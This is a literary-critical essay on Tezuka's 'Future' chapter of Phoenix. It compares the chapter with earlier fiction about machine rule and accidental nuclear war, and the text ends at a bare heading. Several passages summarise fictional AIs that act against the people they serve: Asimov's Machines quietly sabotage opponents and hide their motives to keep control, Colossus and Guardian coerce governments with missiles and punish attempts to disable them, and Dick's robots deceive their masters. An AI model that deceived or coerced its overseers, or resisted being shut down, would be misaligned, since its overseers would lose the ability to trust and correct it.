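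The example does not show that Tezuka had this reasoning in mind. Badman was judging what is on the page, and readers should not have to supply an equation to make sense of a story's central event. Two readers on Goodreads had related reactions. One thought the book gave little reason to care about so much death and rushed towards its ending. The other, Tom Ewing, called it a study in folly and futility, which suggests a possible defence of Tezuka. If the war is meant as satire, it is still unexplained, but its absurdity may be deliberate, and carefully explaining the computers' reasons might have made them seem more respectable than he wanted.

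The example also leaves out the step that most needs explaining, which is how a refusal to yield becomes a nuclear war. A city that refused to return two fugitives might face only a protest, a break in trade or years of bad relations. Perhaps each computer made a threat that it was sure it would never have to carry out, then carried it out because an infallible machine does not retract a threat. Perhaps one of them decided to strike before the other could. The summaries do not support either explanation over the other.

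A contest between two players also cannot explain the destruction of five cities. The other three cities' computers had no stake in the quarrel, and so no reason to stand firm. Alliances or indiscriminate retaliation could have drawn them in, but Tezuka would have had to establish those rules before the quarrel began, so Badman's criticism holds on this point.

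## Earlier stories of machine rule and accidental war

Badman's complaint that the computers have no intelligible reason for their war could be made about much of the fiction of the period. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a survey of atomic war in fiction, Brians finds that in most stories the war starts by accident or without explanation, and that few writers offer a reasonable justification for something so mad. By 1967 novelists had imagined computers that managed the world economy, machines that launched missiles on a false alarm, and two national computers that joined forces to rule everyone. Tezuka departs from these stories mainly by having his two ruling machines quarrel with each other.

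### Tezuka's earlier wars

In Tezuka's science fiction of the late 1940s and 1950s, people build the terrible weapons and usually start the wars. *Metropolis* (1949) comes closest to an exception. A secret society called the Red Party orders a scientist to create Michi, an artificial human it wants to use as a weapon. The scientist hides Michi and raises the child as his own. When the society's leader later reveals the truth, Michi goes mad with rage and leads the society's slave robots against their masters and then against the city.

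Michi, an artificial being, declares war on humanity as a rebel with no authority over anyone, whereas Hallelujah is a government whose citizens are used to obeying it. Another difference is that people end Michi's revolt, though partly by luck. Michi's cells depend on radiation from artificial sunspots, and Michi dies after a group of humans destroys the device that produces the sunspots.

*Metropolis* begins with a scientist reflecting that dinosaurs and sabre-toothed tigers flourished and then developed too far to survive, and wondering whether intelligence will lead humans to the same end. This idea is very close to the theory of the biologist Oka Asajirō, which strengthens Godart's guess that Tezuka knew of Oka's work. Tezuka was therefore already writing about human self-destruction, without a computer as the cause, eighteen years before "Future".

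In *The Future World* (1951), published in English as *Nextworld*, bomb tests by the nuclear powers, the Star Nation and the Uran Union, produce the Fumoon, a new species more intelligent than humans. A scientist warns an international conference about them, but nobody listens. According to the *Next World* page on Tezuka's official website, the Fumoon foresee the end of the Earth and leave in flying saucers with 50,000 species of animals and 500 "docile" humans. The Fumoon thus decide which people will live, and prefer obedient ones, though no human has asked them to choose. The two governments themselves start the war between their countries, and their leaders can still make peace.

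Rock also appears in this book, as a young reporter from the Star Nation. Tezuka reused his characters in different roles, as a film studio reuses its actors. The police arrest Rock for holding a time bomb that somebody else left with him, and he gets out by agreeing to spy on the Uran Union. In *Future*, published sixteen years later, he again gives in to pressure from a government and gives up his girlfriend on its orders.

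Tezuka had planned a sad ending for *The Future World*. In a memoir excerpted on the *Next World* page, he explains that he changed it because the Korean War had been suspended and Japan had signed the San Francisco peace treaty. But the two volumes came out in January and February 1951, before armistice talks began in Korea that July and Japan signed the treaty that September. Tezuka may have confused hopes of peace with peace itself, or misremembered the order of events. Either way, he had already considered a story in which a quarrel between great powers ends with no rescue, and he drew such a story in "Future".

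In *Point X in the Pacific* (1953), the Republic of Cosmopolitan wants to impress its rival, Eurasia, by testing a bomb that makes the air explode in a chain reaction. Sam, a retired gangster, plans to kidnap the inventor, who has spent fifteen years on the weapon, but finds that the inventor has killed himself out of remorse. Sam and his son then destroy the bomb. Tanaka points out that Tezuka drew the story a year before the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and made nuclear testing a major public issue in Japan.

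Sam can prevent the disaster without any official position, as long as he reaches the bomb before the test. In *The Age of the Deluge* two years later, the secret Japanese arsenal explodes by itself, so Tezuka had also written about a nuclear catastrophe that nobody ordered. None of these stories has a machine that people trust to decide for them.

### A machine that forecasts politics

Abe Kōbō had put such a machine, or something close to it, at the centre of *Inter Ice Age 4*. The novel appeared in instalments in 1958 and 1959, and several critics consider it the first full-length science fiction novel in Japanese. Its narrator, Professor Katsumi, has developed a computer in Tokyo that predicts human behaviour. A similar computer in Moscow already makes political forecasts. According to Time magazine's review of the English translation, both computers predict that "the future would see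 a Communist society" throughout the world.

A forecast of this kind can affect politics as strongly as an order, even though it formally only states a fact and leaves governments free to act as they like. If voters and ministers believe that communism will win whatever they do, its opponents have less reason to resist and its supporters have more reason to act. Katsumi's institute recognises this danger and tries to avoid politics by forecasting the life of one private individual. The man it chooses is murdered before the work can begin, but the computer can still read his mind.

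The retreat from politics fails. The polar ice is melting, and Katsumi's associates and the government are secretly breeding children with gills to live in the rising sea. The computer predicts that Katsumi will refuse to go along with this. His associates act on the prediction, and he dies as a result. His unborn child becomes one of the water-breathers. The associates decide to condemn Katsumi themselves, but they treat the forecast as if it had already settled the matter.

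Abe's computer differs from Hallelujah in how it overrides people. Katsumi has to argue with a machine that can represent his own thoughts, including his objections, so he cannot say that it has overlooked his point of view. Hallelujah seems to make no effort to understand the people it commands, and Rock obeys his orders even though he knows he disagrees with them.

Arkady Strugatsky, a leading Soviet science fiction writer, translated Abe's book into Russian in 1965. Allik notes in *Between Ice Age and Inter Ice Age* that the Japanese Communist Party had recently expelled Abe for demanding artistic independence, and describes the book's view of the future as ambivalent. The novel's forecast of a communist world is therefore hardly a simple endorsement. The novel also had different readers from Tezuka's comic. Allik explains in *From the ice age to the inter ice age* that *Sekai*, the journal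 that serialised it, was aimed at intellectuals, while Tezuka's readers found Hallelujah in a comics magazine.

### False alarms and automatic retaliation

Computers with a much narrower task cause the nuclear war in Komatsu Sakyō's *Fukkatsu no hi* (1964), published in English as *Virus*. A germ developed as a weapon kills almost everyone on Earth except about 10,000 people in Antarctica. Some years later, a Japanese seismologist named Yoshizumi predicts a great earthquake in Alaska. American officers among the survivors realise that it could destroy an early-warning station, and that the Automatic Reaction System, the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, would treat the loss as a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union has left behind a similar system, and some of its missiles may be aimed at Antarctica.

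An anti-Soviet president had commissioned the American system. Voters removed him, and his successor was preparing a disarmament treaty when the epidemic struck. But the computer remained in place, and a general switched it on shortly before he died. It continues to carry out a policy that the country had rejected, even though the American government no longer exists and its enemy is dead. Yoshizumi and an American officer travel to Washington to turn it off, but they reach the bunker too late. Radiation from the Soviet warheads happens to change the germ into a form that does not hurt humans, a piece of luck that recalls the harmless gas in *The Future World*.

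Komatsu's war is entirely accidental, since hardly any government is left to start one. The computer mistakes an earthquake for an attack, then follows a rule that people, rather than the computer, chose. A similar automatic system appears earlier in Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959), a novel about people in a deep underground shelter. According to Brians, the enemy in the novel starts the war by accident and the other side's machines continue it automatically.

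*Fail-Safe* (1962), by the Americans Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, gives machines even less to decide. In the novel, set in 1967, an off-course airliner, at first unidentified, causes an alert, and American bombers fly to points they may pass only if they receive a special code. An unnoticed technical failure sends the code to one group of six bombers. Its commander, Colonel Grady, tries to check the order by radio, but Soviet jamming blocks the reply, and he flies on towards Moscow.

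To stop the attack, the President orders fighters to shoot down the bombers and helps the Soviet defences find them. He finally reaches Grady by radio and tries to persuade him that there is no war. Grady has been trained to treat any late recall as an enemy trick, so he ignores it. Under his instructions, the President's voice is further evidence that the war is real. Hallelujah would have much the same difficulty with any message from Lengud.

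Grady's rule makes some sense, because an enemy could try to imitate the President. The same suspicion does harm on the Soviet side, where an American general truthfully tells the air defence commander that one of the planes carries no bombs. The commander mistrusts him and sends fighters after it anyway, which helps the bombers get through. Once Moscow is certain to be lost, the President offers to destroy New York in exchange, to prove that the attack was a mistake. Both cities are destroyed, but the full war does not follow. Brians finds this bargain the least persuasive part of the novel. It depends, at least, on two leaders who can admit an error and accept a terrible loss because of it, and neither of Tezuka's computers could admit an error without giving up its claim of infallibility.

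### Machines that agree with each other

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) depicts computers in charge of more than weapons. In 2052, a computer called a Machine manages the economy of each of the world's four regions. When small inefficiencies appear, Stephen Byerley, the elected head of the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are ignoring the computers' instructions, and he wants to suppress the movement. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are slightly harming their opponents' careers and businesses to stay in control.

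Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. The Machines have extended it to humanity as a whole. They believe people need them for peace and prosperity, so they protect themselves, and they conceal their reasons to avoid resistance. Byerley is horrified that people have lost control of their future. Calvin replies that they never had control, because economic and natural forces always governed them, and that the Machines will at least end war.

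Like Hallelujah, the Machines give no explanations, but they do far less harm to people who obstruct them. The four Machines also share an aim, which Tezuka's computers apparently do not. They all follow the same law, so they have no reason to compete once they agree on the facts. Hallelujah and Lengud's computer govern separate cities, and nothing in the accounts of the chapter suggests that either has a duty to the other's people. Asimov's hopeful ending depends on the Machines' shared law at least as much as on their intelligence.

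Asimov also wrote a comic story about the opposite case. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), people credit a giant computer with winning a war in space, but three of the men responsible admit to each other that they falsified its data or its conclusions because they did not trust them. The computer's reputation depends on their secret corrections. Rock, an official in Yamato, could have saved his girlfriend in the same way when he was given an order he disliked, but he carried it out.

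*Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, has the closest match to Tezuka's pair of computers. The United States of North America builds a computer, Colossus, and gives it irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons. The President is glad to be free of the burden and believes that an unemotional machine will make the world safer. Charles Forbin, who led the project, has doubts. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer called Guardian, and both machines ask for a communication link. Their exchanges begin with mathematics and quickly go beyond anything their makers understand.

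The two governments cut the line to protect their military secrets. Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both computers refuse to stop the missiles until the governments restore the line. The leaders give in. Although each machine has fired at the other's country, they are acting together against both governments. Later, Colossus detects an attempt to disable the weapons during maintenance and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile as punishment.

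In terms of the game of chicken, Colossus gets its way because its opponents are willing to yield. Jones avoids a contest between two equally stubborn machines by having them discover a common purpose almost at once.

The three stories that give both sides political computers all place the rival in Moscow. Abe's computers agree in their forecasts, Jones's merge, and Tezuka's go to war. If Badman reads the map correctly, Lengud's location gives the chapter the Cold War rivalry that readers in 1967 knew well, with Japan in place of the United States.

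### What Tezuka changed

The table compares the works by the power people give machines and by what happens when something goes wrong. It includes *The Future World* as an example of a war run entirely by people.

| Work | What people hand over | Does a machine err? | How the machines treat each other | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | The economy of each world region | Only on purpose | They cooperate | Nobody tries after Calvin's explanation |
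| *The Future World* (1951) | Nothing | No machine decides | Does not apply | Yes, but the leaders make peace very late |
| *Inter Ice Age 4* (1958–59) | Forecasts, which others act on | It predicts Katsumi's refusal correctly | Their political forecasts agree | Katsumi resists and fails |
| *Fail-Safe* (1962) | The sending of an attack code | Yes, through a technical fault | No contact | Partly, at the cost of two cities |
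| *Fukkatsu no hi* (1964) | Nuclear retaliation | Yes, it mistakes an earthquake for an attack | No discussion | Possibly, but the attempt comes too late |
| *Colossus* (1966) | Nuclear defence, irreversibly | No fault, but it exceeds its task | They combine | No |
| "Future" (1967–68) | The government of a city | At least one must, if they dispute a fact | They quarrel and go to war | No account describes an attempt |

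Tezuka's computers have wider authority than most of the others. Komatsu's system controls weapons but not clothes or marriages, and Asimov's Machines manage production but don't seem to command armies. Colossus does gain power over everything, but Jones's novel is about how it takes that power while Forbin plots against it. Tezuka's chapter opens long after any such struggle would have ended, when Hallelujah already has that power and the people of Yamato treat its orders as part of ordinary life.

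Colossus predicts that Forbin and the rest of humanity will one day respect and even love it. Yamato might be such a society several centuries later, although Rock's anger at the railway shows that even a loyal official may not love the computer he obeys. The comparison also helps explain the lack of resistance in "Future". Forbin remembers a time before Colossus and knows how it was built, but if Yamato's governing computers are as old as they seem, nobody there has known any other kind of rule.

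The quarrel between the computers is the bigger change from earlier stories. Machines exchange missiles in *Fukkatsu no hi*, but they have no dispute with each other and would fire in the same way at an empty country. In most stories of machine rule, the conflict is between people and machines. According to Brians, computer faults cause fewer fictional nuclear wars than one might expect, and intelligent defence computers that take control of humanity are more common. "Future" combines machine rule with accidental war. Its computers already have control, and they cause a nuclear war without any detectable fault in their wiring.

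Philip K. Dick's "The Defenders" (1953) used a similar setting for nearly the opposite purpose. People shelter underground, believing that robots are fighting for them on the surface, but the robots stopped fighting long ago and have been lying to their masters. Dick's robots disobey to keep the peace, and people live because the machines have better judgement than they do. Tezuka's characters also live underground and trust machines with their safety, but his machines have no better judgement than the leaders who ruined the surface.

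### What Tezuka is known to have read

Despite these similarities, the evidence of influence on Tezuka points to other writers. Tanaka names Karel Čapek, H. G. Wells, Goethe and Dostoevsky as influences, and does not mention Abe, Komatsu, Asimov or Jones. Tezuka could have read any of these last four. However, *Colossus* came out only a year before the chapter began, and a Japanese artist could have thought of two rival computers without it, since there were already two rival governments in the Cold War.

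A shared plot idea is weak evidence of influence, since even a shared title can mislead. Tezuka's *The Future World* has the same title in Japanese as *Things to Come*, a 1936 film that Wells wrote about a long war and the society that follows it. In an afterword quoted on the *Next World* page, Tezuka insisted that he saw the film only long after drawing the book, and added that it made him yawn. He also said that he had seen only one still from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* when he drew his own *Metropolis*.

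Čapek is a better documented source. His play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", and its artificial workers exterminate the humans who made them. Tanaka thinks Tezuka clearly had the play in mind when he created Astro Boy, but that the two men differed because Čapek foresaw the end of humanity while Tezuka kept his hope in human wisdom. "Future" is closer to Čapek than that contrast suggests, since humanity dies out in it and both works end with a new beginning. In the last act of *R.U.R.*, two robots fall in love, and the only surviving man sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. In Tezuka's chapter, Masato watches over the return of life.

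Goethe's *Faust* may have influenced Tezuka's depiction of Saruta's laboratory. In the second part of the play, a scholar creates a tiny artificial man who can live only inside a glass flask. The creature finally breaks the glass and dissolves in the sea, where he must begin again as the simplest form of life. Saruta's animals also die outside their glass tubes, and life on Tezuka's ruined Earth also starts again in the sea. Tezuka had drawn a comic version of the play in 1950. The connection is only probable, and it concerns the scientist on the surface. No literary source is established for the computers below ground.

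### Japan in 1967 and 1968

Tezuka also had examples in Japan. The national railways began reserving seats by computer in 1960, and by 1965 a large bank was using one to handle deposits across its branches. In the autumn of 1967, a delegation of Japanese business leaders toured the United States to study "management information systems", which were meant to bring a company's figures together for its managers. In August 1968, as the chapter was ending, the cabinet adopted a policy on the wider use of computers in government ministries.

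These computers kept accounts, sorted records and sold tickets. They gave managers facts or carried out rules, and nobody proposed letting one choose the country's laws. But a company that buys an expensive system to inform its decisions may soon find it awkward to overrule it, and Tezuka could arrive at Rock and the mayor just by extending that awkwardness over many centuries.

There had been a similar period of enthusiasm for nuclear technology. Yamamoto, writing about *Astro Boy*, describes how Japanese politicians, scientists and journalists praised the peaceful use of nuclear energy while fearing nuclear weapons. Tezuka shared some of this optimism. Astro Boy's Japanese name is Atom, and in 1960 Tezuka named the robot's new sister Uran, after uranium. Tanaka reads these names as a sign that the campaign for peaceful atomic energy influenced even an artist who deeply feared the abuse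 of science. In "Future", Tezuka again combined computers with nuclear technology, but this time they destroy the last cities.

Prime Minister Satō's non-nuclear promise of December 1967 came too late to have suggested the plot, since a monthly magazine prepares its issues well in advance. But the first instalments reached readers while Japan was publicly renouncing the weapons that Yamato has in the story. In January 1968, Satō also confirmed in parliament that Japan would rely on American nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The decision to use such weapons in Japan's defence therefore already lay with the American president, whom Japanese voters could not remove. The people of Yamato are in a comparable position, although a computer rather than a person decides for them.

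### How far the chapter was a pioneer

"Future" was early for a comic, but Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4* had dealt with a computer's power over politics nine years before. The novel is about delegated political judgement only if the phrase is used loosely, because its computer forecasts what will happen and people decide what to do about it, even when they behave as though they had no choice. Komatsu's computer launches missiles under a rule that human officials wrote. Hallelujah decides for itself what Yamato should do, so of these three Japanese works, "Future" is the first in which a machine openly governs.

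Three works are too few to establish that "Future" was the first story in Japan to feature a governing computer. Brians deals almost entirely with fiction in English, and an earlier example might exist among the many short science fiction stories in Japanese magazines of the 1960s or among Tezuka's own 700 titles. In English, Asimov had put computers in charge of the world economy seventeen years before, so the idea of rule by machine was already well established internationally. The war between two such rulers is more likely to be original to "Future", since none of the other works compared here contains one.

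The description "about delegating political judgement" also needs qualification. The computers disappear about halfway through the book, and no summary describes anyone handing power to Hallelujah. Jones fully explains why the President trusts Colossus, and Asimov has Byerley and Calvin argue over whether the arrangement was worth it, but Tezuka leaves out the decision to hand over power. The first half of his book is an early Japanese story about people who have inherited a machine government and no longer know how to refuse it.

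## Where the story places the blame, and how later versions and readers took it

"Future" has no trial or inquiry after the war, since almost nobody survives to hold one, so readers must decide who was at fault. The story supports three explanations. Readers can blame the computers, which quarrelled and destroyed the cities, or the people who let computers rule them and then obeyed. They can also conclude that civilisation itself took a wrong course and that the computers were only the last symptom. All three explanations can be true at once, but they imply different remedies. Better computers might prevent another disaster if the computers were at fault, but would at most postpone it if the fault lay with civilisation.

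### Blaming the computers

The case against the computers is that, as Badman notes, they cause the destruction in the story. No account mentions a human who wanted the war. Unlike a faulty brake, Hallelujah forms conclusions and gives orders as an official does, so it makes sense to ask whether it decided badly.

However, Badman's comparison of the computers to madmen weakens this case. People usually excuse a madman and ask who gave him a weapon. By that reasoning, if Hallelujah was mad, the blame belongs to the people of Yamato, or to whoever first put a computer in charge of the city.

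The computers also leave the story early. In the Japanese edition that Godart cites, the Phoenix shows Masato the living universe on pages 145 to 151, after the war, and speaks its last words on page 282. Tezuka therefore continued the story for about 130 pages after destroying Hallelujah and its rival, which would be odd if machines were its only villains.

### Blaming the people who obeyed

Badman thinks that in this early part of the book Tezuka is arguing against giving technology too much control at the expense of our humanity. On this reading, Rock's obedience and Masato's refusal matter more than anything the computers do. When Masato says that he has been a machine like Rock, he is accusing himself as well as Rock. In *Phoenix Volume 5*, a later post about another part of the series, Badman writes that computers dehumanise man in "Future" and that man "lets" them control the cities.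 "Lets" implies that people are responsible, although no known scene shows them handing over power.

Tezuka's later work gives this view some support. "Sun" (1986–88), the last part of *Phoenix* he completed, depicts another bleak future, this time ruled by a theocracy that claims to have captured the Phoenix. As under the computers, people live under an authority that claims a special source of truth. Tezuka told a similar story without a ruling computer, so his worry probably concerned this kind of authority at least as much as the machine.

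The plot of "Future" makes it harder to blame obedience, though. The quarrel begins in the uproar over Masato's escape, so the book's one humane act of disobedience sets off the war. If Masato had killed Tamami as ordered, the five cities would presumably have survived that day. Someone who blames obedience can reply that Masato did nothing wrong, and that a system was already in terrible condition if one patrolman's mercy could end the world. That is a good reply, but it shifts the blame from the people who obeyed in 3404 to the system they had inherited.

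Blame for obedience would also fall very unevenly. Rock had choices and a high position, but no one describes the woman he left at the railway as having either. The war killed her, along with every child in the five cities.

### The Phoenix's verdict

Before the war, the Phoenix tells Saruta that civilisation is the disease of the cosmos. After the war, it tells Masato that the disease is the human race, whose evolution "has taken a mistaken course". In its final speech, it laments that humans go wrong each time they evolve, developing their civilisation until they strangle themselves. In these speeches, which are the ones critics quote, the Phoenix mentions neither Hallelujah nor its servants.

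The Phoenix gives Saruta its diagnosis before the quarrel, while all five cities are still standing, so it evidently thinks humanity was sick before the war. It may have in mind the computers' rule, which was already in place, since a civilisation that hands its hardest decisions to machines could well be an example of the illness.

If civilisation is the disease, people might recover by living differently, but if the disease is the human race itself, only extinction will help. The Phoenix does tell Masato that mankind must die out and evolve again. Yet at the end it hopes that the next humans will notice their mistake and use life correctly. That hope makes sense only if humans can live without becoming a disease, so the milder diagnosis, that civilisation is the disease, fits the ending better.

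The Phoenix probably speaks for Tezuka on the subject of life, but its judgement of humans is less certain to be his own. In October 1988, a few months before his death, Tezuka told 1,400 students at his old school in Osaka that the Phoenix symbolised life, that the earth and the sun had the power of life, and that "everything is alive". The Phoenix says much the same to Saruta. But Tezuka also made it a character with moods and purposes, and readers may disagree with it. Badman points out that the bird uses its blood in puzzling ways across the series. It gives Masato immortality, tricks a man in "Space" into an endless cycle of ageing and growing young, and warns the hero of "Resurrection" not to drink.

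One reason to disagree is that the Phoenix's judgment uncomfortably resembles Hallelujah's. The computer condemns every Moopie, including Tamami, and the Phoenix likewise condemns all of humanity, including people whose worst offence was wearing old-fashioned clothes. The Phoenix doesn't fire the missiles, and it grieves over human failure, but a reader who objects to condemning all Moopies to death has some reason to hesitate over condemning all humans.

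### Masato's watch and the slugs

Masato does not seem to choose his task. In Godart's summary, he realises that his body is immortal and that he must wait for life to return. He first tries to speed this up. According to MadInkBeard, he tries to build robots, then to create living things, and finally puts some carbon, hydrogen and oxygen into the ocean and leaves life to evolve. Saruta's creatures had also died when he tried to release them. The living things that people design in this story fail, and life returns after Masato leaves it alone, which fits the view that civilisation went wrong by trying to control too much.

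Tezuka shows the passing ages by drawing Saruta's dome in the same position in panel after panel while the land around it changes. Masato loses his body and becomes, in Godart's translation, a being "who only watches over life". He has lasted longer than any government, but he issues no orders, unlike Hallelujah, which had regulated what people wore and whom they loved.

Before humans return, a species of intelligent slugs appears. Badman covers their history in two short sentences, saying that they evolve, build cities and destroy themselves. Godart's summary omits them.

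Whether the slugs had governing computers affects where the story places the blame. Badman mentions none, and nothing in the other accounts suggests any, but a description this brief could easily have left them out. If the slugs had none, then a civilisation in Tezuka's world can ruin itself without delegating its judgement to machines.

This would not clear Hallelujah of blame, because two similar disasters can have different causes. The slugs are evidence against the broader claim that humanity would have been safe if it had kept computers out of government. So are the wars that had already poisoned the Earth's surface, assuming people started those themselves. Blaming the computers explains the war of 3404 but very little else in the book.

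When humans return, they treat Masato as their creator and god. Tezuka draws him as an old man with a robe and a beard, and Badman thinks Tezuka was having fun with the Western image of God. Godart takes the worship more seriously, as a sign of Tezuka's critical view of organised religion. Masato has tried to talk to these people, but they have hardly begun their history and already revere him without understanding what he is, making him an authority he never asked to be.

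The Phoenix then invites Masato to enter its body, where he finds Tamami and merges with her. On Earth, a hunter sets out to kill the bird, as in "Dawn". Badman sees two ways to read this ending. If the chapter closes the whole series, it offers hope after a long period of suffering. If the series keeps returning to this point, humans have reached it many times and failed every time, and the hope is weaker. The Phoenix's complaint that humanity always evolves wrongly supports the gloomier reading.

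Badman also observes that Tezuka does not explain here what a correct use of life would be. The text best supports the explanation that civilisation took a wrong course, but without that detail the explanation is of little practical use to anyone who wants to prevent such a war. The Phoenix tells humans to live properly, but it is not known to advise on whether a city should keep its computer.

### The living universe and Oka's theory

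Godart's essay helps explain why Tezuka looked for the fault so deep in human history. The Phoenix calls the universe a "cosmozone", a word Tezuka wrote with the Japanese characters for "universe" and "life". To show Masato what this means, it takes him inside an elementary particle, which is structured like a solar system and has a living being at its centre. That being's cells are also made of particles. On a larger scale, our universe is a particle too. Universes gather into something like a cell, and these cells form a living being.

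Godart concludes that life in this story is not a by-product of dead matter, and that the universe is ordered like an organism rather than a machine. Evolution is cyclical, starting again after each destruction, and individual lives return to the larger life when they end. The Phoenix's description of humans as a "disease" is therefore more than an insult, because in a living cosmos one species can harm the whole as an infection in one organ harms a body. Extinction is also less final than it would seem to a citizen of Yamato, since life will evolve again. This helps explain how the Phoenix, a symbol of life, can prescribe extinction.

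Similar ideas predate Tezuka. Godart traces the idea that the smallest particle contains the whole to a Buddhist scripture, the Kegon sutra. The Buddhist philosopher Inoue Enryō (1858–1919) described souls that leave a great store of cosmic life and return to it at death. Godart knows of no evidence that Tezuka read Enryō, and explains the similarity by the popularity of such thinking in Japan from about 1900, including a craze in the 1910s for Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who attributed evolution to a life force.

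Oka's theory that a species' chief advantage overdevelops and kills it comes closer to explaining how the illness works. He set it out in popular lectures from 1904, relying less on natural selection than on orthogenesis, the idea that some inner tendency keeps evolution moving in a fixed direction. Natural selection favours a trait only while it helps its owners to leave offspring, but an inner tendency could keep a trait growing after it had become harmful. That made orthogenesis a good basis for tragedy, though biologists have since abandoned it.

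People used their intelligence to make tools, then calculating machines, and in Tezuka's future the machines make the decisions. On this view, Hallelujah is human intelligence grown beyond people's control rather than an alien tyrant, so the computers would be a symptom of that intelligence. Godart does not apply Oka's argument to the computers, but it extends to them naturally. The slugs also fit, because Oka's rule covered every dominant form of life. Their case suggests that intelligence may be enough without the free hands that Oka also blamed, unless Tezuka gave the slugs hands.

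Tezuka seems to have kept Oka's pattern while leaving people some responsibility for it. If he had followed the theory strictly, nobody would be to blame, since a species is not at fault for a trait it cannot stop developing. But Godart finds that greed drives the growth of civilisation in both *Metropolis* and *Phoenix*, and people can resist greed. The Phoenix also speaks of a mistake that the next humans might realise.

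### What Osaka taught him

Tezuka traced his main theme to two experiences, the air raids on Osaka and a death in a hospital. After the bomb that nearly killed him on the watchtower, he walked to the bank of the Yodogawa River. In the account Tanaka quotes, he saw craters where bodies lay on top of one another, so broken that they no longer looked human. Godart quotes another account, in which a huge number of burned bodies floated in the river. Tezuka called the sight the greatest shock of his life and said that forty years of writing had not healed it. Tanaka estimates that the raids on Osaka between March and August 1945 killed more than 10,000 civilians.

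Later, while training as a doctor, Tezuka watched a patient die in a hospital and saw a peaceful expression appear on the man's face, "like a Buddha". It made him feel that the life in a human body was one small part of a much larger force. Godart notes that the two experiences together resemble the story of the Buddha, who encountered suffering and death before his awakening. Godart adds that they sum up Tezuka's view of technology, since the bomber could destroy life and the hospital could not finally save it.

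Critics draw different lessons about blame from the Osaka air raids. Tanaka traces Tezuka's distrust of leaders to them, which would place the fault with the people in charge. Godart emphasises civilisation as a whole, which puts the fault deeper than its leaders. Neither critic gives a reason for Tezuka to blame machines. Officers chose Osaka as a target, and the crews who flew there under orders were more like Rock, who obeys the computer Hallelujah, than like Hallelujah itself.

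### Robita

Tezuka's affection for robots also counts against the idea that he distrusted machines as such. In "Future", a clumsy, old-fashioned robot called Robita lives in Saruta's dome. Tezuka told readers where it came from more than two years later, in "Resurrection", which ran in COM from October 1970 to September 1971.

That story begins in 2482, when a young man named Leona (Leon in the English edition) dies and a doctor revives him with a largely artificial brain. He now sees living people as lumps of stone. He sees Chihiro, a metal robot built for office work, as a beautiful woman, and the two fall in love. The company that owns Chihiro will not sell her, so they run away and end up among smugglers. As Leona is dying, the smugglers' doctor combines his mind and Chihiro's in a single robot, Robita, according to *Phoenix*, the page about "Resurrection" on Tezuka's official website.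 Manufacturers later copy Robita, and children love the copies for a human quality that newer robots lack.

People wrongly blame a group of the copies, called Robitas, for a boy's death and condemn the group to destruction. In response, the Robitas kill themselves all at once, except for one working on the moon that cannot join them. It causes its owner's death while trying to prove that it is more than a program. Saruta finds it there alone and takes it with him. The latest date in the story is 3344, sixty years before the war in "Future".

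Badman contrasts the two chapters. In "Future" people lose their humanity while still in human bodies, because they let computers control them, but Leona keeps some of his even after becoming a robot. Robita also has no power over Saruta, who can argue with it or ignore it, while Hallelujah gives orders to a whole city. Tezuka seems more concerned with how much authority machines have over people than with the fact that they are machines.

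Tezuka's sympathy for robots seems to extend beyond those with a human being inside, like Robita. Chihiro comes from a factory and ought to have no feelings, yet she learns to love, though Badman complains that Tezuka never really explains how. Astro Boy, too, thinks for himself without a human mind. Brophy (2003), in *Robots, Cyborgs & Androids in the Manga of Osamu Tezuka*, a lecture written for Astro Boy's fictional birthday, lists cute robots, sexual cyborgs and anguished androids among the many artificial beings in Tezuka's comics. This variety makes it unlikely that Tezuka simply feared machines.

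Robita is still not innocent, because it kills a man. Badman wonders whether the robots' suicide and murder mean that people cannot escape their worse nature even in a metal body. If so, the violence came from the robots' human minds, and the story supports the Phoenix's low opinion of humanity. The sentence passed on the Robitas also resembles Hallelujah's order against the Moopies, but nothing in Badman's summary suggests that people needed a computer to tell them to pass it.

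### Phoenix 2772 and the television series

Tezuka reused several parts of the chapter in *Phoenix 2772* (1980), an animated film that he wrote and directed with Taku Sugiyama. All humans in its future begin life in test tubes, and computers select their roles in society, from pilot to politician. Godo, the hero, grows up as a cadet in the care of Olga, a robot nurse. Rock returns as a ruthless candidate for prime minister and sends Godo to capture the Phoenix. Its blood is supposed to heal a dying Earth, but Rock also wants to drink it and live forever.

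The computers in the film sort people but do not destroy them. Godo falls in love with Rena, who is engaged to Rock. The law forbids a man of his rank to love her, and the authorities send him to a labour camp in Iceland. There the state draws energy from deep inside the Earth, which makes the crust unstable, and earthquakes eventually ruin the whole planet. The film attributes this ruin to an energy shortage, a reckless attempt to fix it and politicians who think mainly of themselves, rather than to a conflict between computers or a nuclear war.

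The computers still share some responsibility. If they choose the politicians, they presumably chose Rock, and a system that fixes everyone's role from birth leaves few people able to object to a dangerous project. But in the film, Tezuka has humans make the decisions that kill the Earth. Rock, who followed a computer's orders in 3404, gives the orders himself.

Tezuka kept the living universe, which appears in the Japanese subtitle, meaning "Love's Cosmozone", but dropped the war between computers. He also kept the idea of a machine that loves in Olga, who is jealous, loyal and brave. In the end, Godo gives his life so that the Earth can revive, and the Phoenix turns him into a baby and Olga into a human woman who takes him in her arms. Tezuka probably would not have ended the film that way if he had thought machines were the root of the trouble.

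"Future" came to television in 2004, fifteen years after Tezuka's death, in a thirteen-part series that Ryōsuke Takahashi directed for Tezuka's company. The series spends four episodes on "Dawn", two on "Resurrection", one on "Strange Beings", four on "Sun" and the last two on "Future". Magazine readers saw the world end near the beginning of *Phoenix*, but viewers saw it last, when they already knew Robita's history. This order favours Badman's more hopeful interpretation, in which the chapter closes the series after a long cycle of suffering.

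It is unconfirmed how Takahashi handled the computers and their quarrel. The cast list for "Future" includes Masato at two ages, Tamami, Rock, Robita, a girl and somebody named Adam, but no computer. This may mean that the computers have a smaller part than in the book, but the evidence is slight because cast lists often leave out minor voices. Takahashi must also have shortened something, since the two episodes cover a story of more than 280 pages.

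### Fireball

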